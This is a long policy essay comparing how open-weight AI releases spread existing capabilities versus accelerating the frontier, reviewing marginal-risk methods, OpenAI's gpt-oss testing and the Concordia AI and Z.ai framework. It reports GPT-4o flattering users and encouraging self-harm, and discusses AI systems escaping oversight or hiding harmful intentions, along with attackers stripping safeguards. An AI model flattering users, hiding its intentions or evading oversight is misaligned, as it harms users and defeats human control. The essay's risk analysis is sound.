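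Alibaba responded to K3's launch three days later by previewing Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promising to publish the weights. It had previously kept its largest models closed. Meanwhile, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a public letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined them over the following weekend but Anthropic did not.

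K3 is most likely to bring new capabilities forward through what Moonshot published with it. The company released a technical report, fast low-level code for running the model, and tools for operating large numbers of AI agents, which is much the kind of material that feeds one of Cottier's cascades. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its previous generation, Kimi K2. At Amodei's rough rate of a fourfold efficiency gain per year, that is eight months of progress. A leading laboratory would gain all eight months only if it knew none of the methods and was no more efficient than K2, which is very unlikely.

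Interconnects traces part of K3's design to Gated Delta Networks, which academics introduced in late 2024 as a way for models to handle long texts with less compute. Related designs then appeared in open models from Alibaba and others, and in K3 by mid-2026. The published idea took less than two years to reach a model near the frontier, and several groups improved it along the way.

Moonshot benefited from K3 before the public did. Late in development, an early version of the model did most of the work of optimising the low-level code that runs on the team's chips. That could help Moonshot finish its next model sooner, whether or not anyone else can download K3.

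K3 could also slow the frontier down. Dean Ball, who supports open models and works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees, arguing that open weights reduce closed laboratories' profits and valuations, though he doubts this will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming among the world's most valuable companies. Any slowdown would take years to show.

### The cases compared

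The table treats each release separately, and the word "inference" marks answers that go beyond what the sources document.

| Release | Was the capability new? | Who gained access? | Did a later capability arrive sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, closed (2020) | Yes | OpenAI's customers | Probably. Cottier estimates that it sped up DeepMind and Google by six months (90% interval 1–18). Inference: this moved the frontier too. |
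| OPT-175B, weights on request (2022) | No | Hundreds to thousands of approved researchers | No documented case |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight (2023–2024) | No | Anyone with the hardware, or a company to host the model. Inference: Llama 3.1 405B gave them its capabilities about five months early. | More research followed the first Llama, but no documented advance at the frontier |
| o1, closed (2024) | Yes | OpenAI's customers | Inference: somewhat, by showing rivals that reasoning models worked |
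| DeepSeek-R1, open-weight (2025) | No, but far cheaper to use | Anyone with the hardware, customers of many hosts, and developers who built on it | Inference: perhaps slightly, and more through its paper than its weights |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (2026) | No | Users who wanted low prices or could not get the best closed models | Too early to tell |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (2026) | No, except perhaps in web design | Customers Moonshot could not serve, and organisations that wanted control of a near-frontier model | Too early to tell. Inference: its published methods are the likeliest route. |

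## Which effect is larger for open-weight releases?

Most open-weight releases so far have probably done more to spread existing capabilities than to speed up the development of new ones. The argument for this view is that open-weight models trail the best public models, their makers have less compute than the leading laboratories, and most advances that moved the frontier came from the laboratories with the most compute. If so, an open-weight model rarely contains anything the leaders lack, and the people who build on it seldom have the means to overtake them. But the release gives many users capabilities they would otherwise have had to wait for. Lambert gives a short version of this argument in Interconnects, saying that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models then make those tasks much cheaper.

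### Open-weight models and the frontier

Epoch AI lists 23 models that set a record on its general index between March 2023 and June 2026, counting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all of them, and all are closed. Among open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B was about one point below the record when it was released, DeepSeek-R1 three points and Kimi K3 five. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so Llama 3.1 405B may have matched the record. In the first five months of 2026 the average gap was eight points, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11.

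An open-weight model can still be ahead on some tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they probably favor its model.

An open-weight model that scores below the leading models can still use a better method, which the leading developers can learn from. The gap in scores is therefore good evidence that open-weight releases seldom have new capabilities, but much weaker evidence that they contribute nothing to the development of later capabilities.

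### Their makers' compute

The laboratories behind most of the best open-weight models have much less compute than the leaders. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100-class chips to work with. He adds that Chinese laboratories have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves them a larger share of their chips for training.

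But rich companies publish weights too. Meta has had plenty of compute, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, Epoch AI had reported that Meta would keep its next generation of models closed at first and "eventually" offer open versions. The compute gap between open and closed developers depends on decisions like this one, and a single large company could narrow it by choosing to release its weights.

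### The origin of new methods

Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model, the laws relating compute to performance, and reasoning models, but laboratories with less money might also have invented them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the main stage of training for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. The Google team that designed the Transformer ran its experiments on one machine with eight GPUs.

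These estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Barnett also had no data on methods that closed laboratories keep secret. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount needed was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so discoveries that need little computation may become rarer.

Exploiting a method often takes far more compute than discovering it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made developers with the most compute tens of thousands of times as efficient, while small developers gained about as much from algorithms as from better hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises capabilities only as far as the available training compute allows, so even a leap in algorithms might bring little progress until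 developers acquire more chips.

The leaders are therefore likely to reach new capabilities first, but some of the ideas they use may come from elsewhere, perhaps from a university group with eight GPUs. This possibility is the weakest point in the argument that open-weight releases do more to spread existing capabilities than to accelerate the frontier.

### The case for a larger acceleration effect

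People who think open releases accelerate AI substantially can point to this kind of feedback. Gated Delta Networks, for example, went from academic research to near-frontier models in less than two years. Research across fields also suggests why openness might speed up progress. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, in areas from superconductors and AI to programming contests and Formula 1, and found that records tended to come in bursts separated by long periods of stagnation.

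Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a model in which each attempt either starts from scratch or tries to improve one component of the best existing solution. The number of records after n attempts then grows roughly as n/ln n. If everyone started from scratch, it would grow only as ln n. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts would produce about 80% more records when people can build on the best work so far, compared with 10% more when everyone starts from scratch. Yin and Wang treat the effect of openness as a testable prediction of the model.

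However, an open-weight release usually doesn't give outsiders the best work so far. They improve a model that is months behind the one the leaders are improving in private. Testing an idea also costs almost nothing in a programming contest, which is rarely the case when it requires training a large model. Open releases probably do produce some feedback of this kind, but there is little reason to expect an effect as large as the theoretical model implies.

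Some ideas also spread quickly without open weights. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, a closed model.

Open-weight releases might speed up the frontier through competition, even if the leading developers learn nothing from them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved over its sample. According to its economic model, this doubled the competitive pressure on closed developers and made their existing models lose value faster. These developers then have more reason to train and launch replacements soon.

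But the leaders already put each other under great pressure. The Decoder reports that the top position on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks. A laboratory that expects a closed rival to overtake it within two months already has to move quickly, whatever open-weight developers do. In the economic model, closer open-weight competition also works against acceleration, because it leaves the developer of a better closed model with a smaller share of the value that model creates.

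Full openness could even remove the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a world in which all N laboratories publish every finding immediately. No laboratory can get ahead by doing more research, so each has a 1/N chance of winning regardless of how much it does. Each also takes into account all the danger its research creates, because that research advances every laboratory at once. If laboratories publish after a delay, part of the race returns. Today's leaders publish few of their methods, so this result mainly shows that a little openness and complete openness could affect racing in opposite ways.

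Acceleration may also be the larger effect because small speedups could accumulate. Speeding up AI progress by a few weeks each year would matter little at first, but the total could reach many months by the time AI is much more powerful.

### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has measured the two effects well enough to compare them directly, so the numbers here are assumptions. Let s be the share of yearly frontier gains that open releases supply, and let m be the fraction of that share that would otherwise have been missing. Without open releases, the frontier would move at 1 − sm of its actual speed, and a year's progress would take

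12 / (1 − sm) months.

If open releases supply 10% of the gains and half of that would have been missing without them, then sm is 5%. A year's progress would take 12.6 months without open releases, so they bring the frontier forward by about 0.6 months per year.

The 10% figure is a guess, but not an absurd one. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective, while the compute in top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods account for about a fifth of the combined gain. For the share to be 10%, about half of the progress from shared methods must have come through open-weight releases. That is probably an overestimate, since methods also spread in other ways.

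For diffusion, suppose most actors now get a capability four months after it first appears in a closed model, and would have waited 24 months without open releases. Open releases then give them the capability 20 months sooner, which is over 30 times the yearly acceleration of the frontier.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Frontier moves sooner, per year | Actors get access sooner | Years until accumulated acceleration exceeds diffusion |
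|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of gains, half otherwise missing, 24-month wait | 0.6 months | 20 months | 32 |
| 30% of gains, half otherwise missing, 24-month wait | 2.1 months | 20 months | 9 |
| 40% of gains, all otherwise missing, 24-month wait | 8 months | 20 months | 2.5 |
| 10% of gains, half otherwise missing, 6-month wait | 0.6 months | 2 months | 3 |
| 30% of gains, half otherwise missing, 6-month wait | 2.1 months | 2 months | Less than 1 |

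The last column assumes that the leaders would never have found the missing methods on their own, but they probably would have. If they would have found each one within a year, only the latest year's methods would be missing at any time, and the acceleration in the first row would stay at about 0.6 months instead of growing as open releases continued.

The result also depends heavily on how long people would otherwise have waited. Twenty-four months is too long for a business that could pay for a cheap closed service, and perhaps too short for a laboratory that needs to examine a model's internals. Commey assumes average waits of about 13 months for sophisticated adversaries and 17 for defenders. With access after four months, the gain falls to nine months for the adversaries and 13 for the defenders. The diffusion effect is still much larger than that of a year's acceleration.

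These figures cover all open-weight releases together, so the effects of a single release are smaller. If ten similar releases made up a year's contribution, each would bring the frontier forward by about two days on the first row's estimate. A single release might also bring diffusion forward by only a short time, such as the six weeks between GLM-5.2 and the planned release of Kimi K3's weights.

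### Comparing months of acceleration with months of access

The difference between 20 months and 0.6 months doesn't settle which effect matters more, because the value of a month of access depends on who gains it. Getting a good model 20 months sooner benefits a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, but it also helps a gang that extorts money from hospitals. Commey therefore weights each group's gain separately, by how much protection a defender gets from a given amount of capability and how much damage an attacker does with it. He also adds a penalty because nobody can recall released model weights.

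If frontier development speeds up by a month, safety researchers and governments have a month less to prepare for capabilities that nobody has yet seen. Open-weight models also reach each capability a month sooner if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. Diffusion doesn't change when a capability first appears, but it shortens the time before many people have it, so it mainly affects preparations that begin once the danger is known.

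In the first row of the table, a month of acceleration would have to matter about 32 times as much as a month of access for the two effects to be equally important. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, and who thinks researchers are close to learning how to prevent it, could reasonably believe a month of acceleration matters that much. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases might also consider acceleration more important, but would welcome it.

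### What the trend data show

In principle, a large acceleration should be visible in the frontier's rate of progress. A researcher could predict the frontier's path from data before a major open-weight release, then check whether later models beat the prediction. The effect should appear only after laboratories have had time to adopt the new methods and train a model with them. Ideally, the researcher would know when each model finished training, because a competitor's release can change launch dates without changing how quickly capabilities appear.

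The main difficulty is finding a comparison group. Every laboratory can download the weights on the same day, so nobody can observe a similar laboratory that went without them. One could compare fields where a release was especially useful with fields where it wasn't. For DeepSeek-R1, the first group would be mathematics and programming, but progress in both probably sped up anyway once laboratories learned to train reasoning models.

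Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for changes of this kind. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each trend and compared how well they predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the general index, a mathematics index, and the length of tasks that models can complete. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but there were few early data for it.

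When reasoning models arrived, laboratories were also using more reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and training with more compute. Leading laboratories were increasingly using their own models for research. These changes could speed up frontier progress without any open-weight release. R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, so almost any change that followed R1 also followed the first reasoning models.

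Even the date of the acceleration is uncertain. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that progress on its index rose from about 8 points a year to 15, most likely in April 2024. But the 90% confidence interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Meta released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B during that period, and closed developers also released many models. Llama 3 came out ten days after the most likely date, so it can't explain a change on that date. R1 came out five months after the interval ended, but the analysis allowed for only one change, so it could have missed a smaller one in 2025.

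Later data don't show an obvious effect of R1 either. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 12.4 points in the year after R1's release, slightly less than the average of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024. But only two of the 13 record-setting reasoning models came out before R1, too few to show how fast the frontier was moving before its release. Kimi K3 is too recent for such a test. By September 1, 2026, no model on the index had passed the record that Claude Fable 5 set in June, a month before K3's launch.

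An effect as small as the one in the first row of the table would probably not be detectable in these data. If 5% of progress would not have happened without open releases, those releases would add about 0.7 points a year to the index. In August 2025, the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model extended about three points either side of the trend, and the effect would take more than four years to move the frontier that far. Comparing the slopes of two long trends would be somewhat more sensitive, but the frontier rarely goes that long without some other large change. The trend data are therefore evidence against a large, sudden acceleration from R1, but they are consistent with a small one or none.

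### Conditions that would reverse the answer

Acceleration could become the larger effect if an open-weight model reached or passed the frontier. The leaders could then train their models on its answers, examine how it worked and perhaps continue training from its weights. Today they have little reason to do this with a model worse than their own. Lambert thinks Kimi K3 should make people more confident that a Chinese laboratory could take the lead, partly because these laboratories seem to achieve more with less money. Diffusion would also increase, since everyone with the hardware would have the best model immediately. Acceleration would be the larger effect only if the leaders learned a great deal from the model, or if many people could already have paid for one almost as good.

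A leading laboratory could have a similar effect by publishing its secret methods. Each of the largest developers probably knows things that the others don't, and all of them have enough compute to use what they learn. At Amodei's rough rate of progress, a technique that doubled training efficiency would save a rival that lacked it up to six months. A company that published only a paper and kept its weights private might accelerate the frontier a lot while immediately spreading hardly any existing capabilities to more actors.

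The answer could also be different in fields that need little compute, because outsiders there can reach new capabilities without waiting for a leading laboratory to scale up their ideas. Image generation has come closer to this than language models have. The open-weight model Stable Diffusion was seldom the best available, but outsiders used it to develop techniques such as ControlNet, which lets a user control the layout of a picture or the pose of a person in it. In coding, Interconnects expects open models to stay close to the leaders because public code is plentiful and a program can check whether an answer works. A small group might get ahead in a narrow part of such a field, and publishing its model would then give the leaders a capability they didn't have.

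## Why do risk assessments treat the two effects differently?

Risk assessments of open-weight models mostly count the harms of diffusion and leave out those of acceleration. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that nearly all the safety policies AI developers had published by April 2026 set capability limits for two kinds of misuse: hacking, and making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses a limit needs extra safeguards. Some developers also test whether a model could automate AI research, but this doesn't measure whether releasing the model would help other laboratories reach new capabilities sooner.

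Risk assessments treat the two effects differently partly because the effects lead to different harms. The other reason is that a developer can test for diffusion before a release but has no comparable test for acceleration.

### Which harms follow from which effect?

Misuse depends mainly on how widely a capability has spread. A gang that wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a capable model it can use without interference, and it hardly cares whether the first such model appeared in March or May. If one in 5,000 actors with a dangerous capability would do serious harm with it, a release that raises the number of actors who have it from 20,000 to 50,000 raises the expected number of attackers from four to ten.

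Open weights also make each attacker more likely to succeed, because safeguards are easier to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) explains that attackers can retrain a model for a harmful purpose or delete the code that blocks dangerous requests. They may find weaknesses in an open-weight model that also exist in similar closed models. Sites that host weights can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not someone who already has a copy.

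*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. The paper also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

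Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it, depends more on acceleration than on spread. A system probably has to be very capable to escape its developer's oversight, so the danger should first arise with the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The risk also depends on how much researchers have learned by then about controlling such systems. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in January 2032, and researchers are equally likely to work out how to control it at any time between January 2030 and January 2034. There is a 50% chance that they will be too late. If the capability arrives a month earlier and their work goes no faster, the chance rises to 52%.

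Automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of developing their successors, also begins at the overall frontier, because the leading laboratories have the best models and the most chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists misuse of open-weight models as one priority and loss of control at developers that automate their own safety work and oversight as another.

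This division is approximate. If a capability arrives sooner, criminals can start misusing it sooner, and defenders have less time to prepare. The first actor to have a capability could also misuse it before anyone else has it.

Diffusion could also make loss of control more or less likely. When more people run very capable models, there are more chances for somebody to be careless. If each of three laboratories independently has a 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them does is about 3%. With 300 equally careful operators, it is about 95%. But open weights also let more people work on the problem. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues more generally that safe open-weight models put safety work "in many hands".

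### How does marginal-risk analysis work?

The usual way to assess an open-weight release is to estimate its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If H is the expected harm at some date, then

marginal risk = H(with the release) − H(baseline).

The baseline matters because a model can look alarming and still change very little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the example of a language model that accurately describes viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The same information was already on the internet, and the paper cites two studies in which a language model did not help someone planning a biological attack significantly more than internet access did.

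They propose six steps for analysing any particular kind of misuse, and work through two examples.

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and how? | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search. | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures. |
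| 2. Describe the risk without open models. | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free. | People have long used Photoshop, and one automated service made over 100,000 such images of women. |
| 3. Describe existing defences. | Defenders run the same tools first, keep several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws. | Social media platforms can remove known images. |
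| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. | The authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. | Users can adapt open models to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use them, and there are documented victims. |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. | Models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. | Stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop. Action against specially adapted models and the images themselves is more practical. |
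| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions. | Defenders will keep access to the best tools and invest in using them. | People will go on misusing existing models even if future ones have better safeguards. |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The first conclusion is now out of date, because GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox would greatly change the evidence at the fourth step. The steps are still useful because they show which part of an old assessment needs updating.

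When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. Some of the disagreement about open weights came from researchers analysing different steps. For example, one researcher might show that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, while another points out that spam filters catch such emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

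This method suits diffusion because the models it compares already exist. The developer can run the same tests on its own finished model, on rival open-weight models it downloads and on closed models it pays to access. It still has to judge how many people would misuse the model and how well society would defend itself, but it can measure the capabilities before deciding whether to publish. To assess acceleration in the same way, the developer would have to compare the models other laboratories will build after the release with those they would have built without it.

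The result of a risk assessment can depend on its baseline. An open-weight model may add little risk compared with other open-weight models but a lot compared with a closed service whose safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well those safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed release is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that a model's effects after release depend heavily on context, and that features useful for medical research can also be used to cause harm.

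Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so acceleration is outside their framework. They say in a footnote that they do not consider "speculative AI takeover scenarios". They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) took nearly the opposite approach. It responded to the US government's request for comments on open model weights by focusing mainly on powerful autonomous systems and the danger of losing human control over them.

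### What did OpenAI find when it tested gpt-oss?

OpenAI made one of the most thorough public estimates of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It examined whether attackers could retrain the model to reach a "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out these questions, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

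Under OpenAI's policy, a capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. For example, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues modified the model OpenAI planned to publish as an attacker might, because testing only the original would have missed what attackers could turn it into. They imagined a skilled group with good training software, its own specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they made one version as capable as possible in biology by training it on specialist material and on using a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking challenges, mostly from public competitions.

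The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without its usual refusals, to represent the most help an attacker might get by tricking the public version. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests.

| Tests of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
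|---|---|---|
| Four main biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the others | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Four external biology tests with SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser; the other two not tested |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks | Neither completed any without help | Not compared |

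OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level, and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. The retrained model clearly outperformed the other open-weight models on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures that are not available online, but it still scored below 36.4%, the level that the best fifth of human experts reached. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

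The comparison with other open-weight models is imperfect because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. An attacker could also have improved DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2, so the study underestimates what those models could do and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The researchers partly accounted for this by testing a commercial research tool that appears to combine DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret because the margin of error on some tests was several points.

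Using o3 without refusals as the closed baseline could bias the result in the other direction, because it assumes that attackers can get round all of o3's safeguards. If the safeguards stop most attackers, gpt-oss helps those attackers more than a comparison of scores suggests, since anyone with enough skill can permanently remove its refusals.

The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, but OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had published before those two models appeared, the same weights would have had a larger marginal risk.

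The hacking tests provide less evidence about marginal risk because they include no other open-weight model. Retraining helped so little in these tests because the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks, which left no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management and trouble using its tools.

OpenAI's policy also tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues did not retrain gpt-oss for it because they judged that the model was not close to the High level and that a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to raise the relevant abilities much. The hacking results give this some support, since hacking depends on similar abilities. OpenAI did test the unmodified model on programming and AI research tasks, where it did no better than the company's existing closed models. On a test of whether it could reproduce code changes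 made by OpenAI staff, it scored two points below the small closed model o4-mini.

Even a complete study of self-improvement would have covered only part of acceleration. It would have tested whether gpt-oss could do AI research, but not whether another laboratory would learn from its design or whether its release would make rivals train their next models sooner. OpenAI also asked about advancing the frontier, but only the open-weight frontier in biology, so a positive answer would have been evidence of diffusion, not acceleration.

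### How does the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework treat open releases?

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, extends this kind of assessment to the whole process of developing and releasing a model. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, co-wrote it with Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has a stake in how strict the rules are.

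In a risk assessment, developers are asked to consider where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The risk is unacceptable when the first three factors together could cause more harm than society can withstand. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable in three years if hospitals and banks have better defences by then.

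Like Wallace and colleagues, Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do. They recommend lower capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers cannot monitor the users of open-weight models or revoke their access. They also point out that attackers can build on each other's work. For example, a professional team might remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves can then download.

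Concordia AI and Z.ai base the precautions for releasing a model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. For a model well below them, simplified tests and self-regulation are enough.

This is reasonable if a closed model already gives attackers the same capability. But closed models have safeguards, so an open-weight model six months behind the frontier could be the first to offer a dangerous capability to people whom closed developers would have blocked. A model's distance from the frontier is a better guide to acceleration than to the spread of capabilities, because leading laboratories have more to learn from a model that equals or surpasses their own.

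The paper partly addresses this problem by also setting "red lines", levels of danger that call for suspending or postponing a release. A model well below the frontier could still cross a red line if the frontier had already moved far enough past that line.

The framework covers misuse and accidents. In one accident it describes, a developer unintentionally weakens a model's safety training while adapting the model for an ordinary purpose. In another, a flaw in a popular model spreads to all the products built on it, and their makers may not install a fix. Both become more likely as more people use and modify the weights, so these risks also increase with diffusion.

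The framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks because it reports no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does. It says the risk will be added if such evidence appears. Yet its red lines, taken from an earlier framework for AI models in general, do include loss of control. It also calls for developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model might hide a harmful intention behind harmless answers. A developer that follows the framework would therefore hold back a model that crossed the red line for loss of control, but would not have to ask whether open release adds to that danger.

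### Does open release make loss of control more likely?

The lack of evidence is not very reassuring here, because nobody has experienced a large-scale loss of control with either open or closed models, so researchers have little to compare. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a developer can correct its mistakes, but nobody can recall published weights. Still, a framework that included every imaginable danger would be hard to use, and the paper does not claim that open release is harmless with respect to loss of control.

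The main argument for worrying less about open models is that closed models are more capable. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports several researchers' reasons for this, and the most common was that any loss of control would appear first inside a leading laboratory. At the recent lag between closed and open models, that would give everyone four to eight months' warning, or somewhat more.

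The author was not convinced, because people outside the laboratories are also building powerful systems, using open-weight models. A laboratory might learn to control its own system during those months, but it could not make everyone with a similar open-weight model use the same method. The calculation with 300 operators illustrates the problem. It exaggerates the danger, however, if most operators lack the hardware to run many copies, or if better closed systems can help contain an escaped model. A later post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, adds that nearly all the defences Dario Amodei proposed in an essay on AI risk assume that attackers do not have the weights.

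These arguments concern diffusion, but open release could also make loss of control more likely through acceleration, by bringing forward the first system capable enough to be dangerous. The trend data suggest that this effect has been small or absent so far. If a single release brings the frontier forward by two days, it raises the chance of being too late by a little over 0.1 percentage points in the example with the January 2032 deadline. That increase would still matter if being too late could kill billions of people, and many such releases would have a larger effect.

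But the same release might help researchers learn how to control AI. Concordia AI and Z.ai include such research among the benefits of open weights. Nobody knows how much time, if any, one release saves safety researchers, but if it let them finish a week sooner, the chance of being too late would fall by about half a percentage point, several times more than two days of acceleration would add.

The paper is therefore right that the evidence does not show open release making loss of control worse. But the evidence doesn't rule it out either, and there are plausible ways it could happen. Listing loss of control as an uncertain risk would have been more consistent, especially as the framework already has a red line for it.

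### Why is acceleration hard to include?

Acceleration leads to harm less directly than spreading existing capabilities does. If an attacker uses gpt-oss to write malicious software, the release contributes directly to the harm. For gpt-oss to contribute to a loss of control in 2030, another laboratory would have to learn something from it, use this in its own training, reach a dangerous capability sooner as a result, and then fail to control the system. OpenAI could reasonably say that the other laboratory should assess the dangers of its own model. But that laboratory will assess what its model can do rather than why it was developed when it was, so the contribution from gpt-oss may not appear in anybody's assessment.

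Many developers share responsibility for accelerating the frontier. If ten releases together bring it forward by a few weeks, each developer can correctly say that its own contribution was only a few days. Misuse can have several causes too, but an investigator may be able to identify the model an attacker used.

The effect on the frontier takes time to appear, but the developer has to decide now. Gated Delta Networks, for example, is an academic idea that later contributed to Kimi K3's design. In late 2024, an assessor would have had to guess which laboratories would adopt it, how they would improve it, and whether they would have thought of something similar anyway.

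Acceleration is hard to attribute to a release, even afterwards, because closed developers publish little about their training. The taxonomy of threat actors notes that shared baselines are often difficult to establish even for misuse, where the models to compare already exist. Not everyone agrees, either, that acceleration should count as a harm.

OpenAI does treat acceleration as a danger when it happens inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level of self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. At the next level, Critical, the company could make an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (perhaps four weeks instead of about twenty), and keep up this pace for several months. OpenAI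 worries that new dangers could then appear faster than people could find and deal with them.

Acceleration is much easier to include in a risk assessment when it happens within the company doing the assessment. OpenAI can measure its own researchers' progress, knows which models they use and can stop development if they are moving too fast. Its policy requires strong protection against theft of the model at the High level, and a halt to further development at the Critical level until adequate safeguards exist. Publishing the weights of a High-level model would presumably make protection against theft pointless, so the policy does restrict some releases that could speed up AI research elsewhere. It does not cover the release of a weaker model built with a useful new training method.

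OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure how close a model is to causing that harm. The harm must also be very large in scale, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon could meet all five. Helping a rival train its next model a few days sooner would fail at least the testing criterion, even if the rival's model later turned out to be dangerous.

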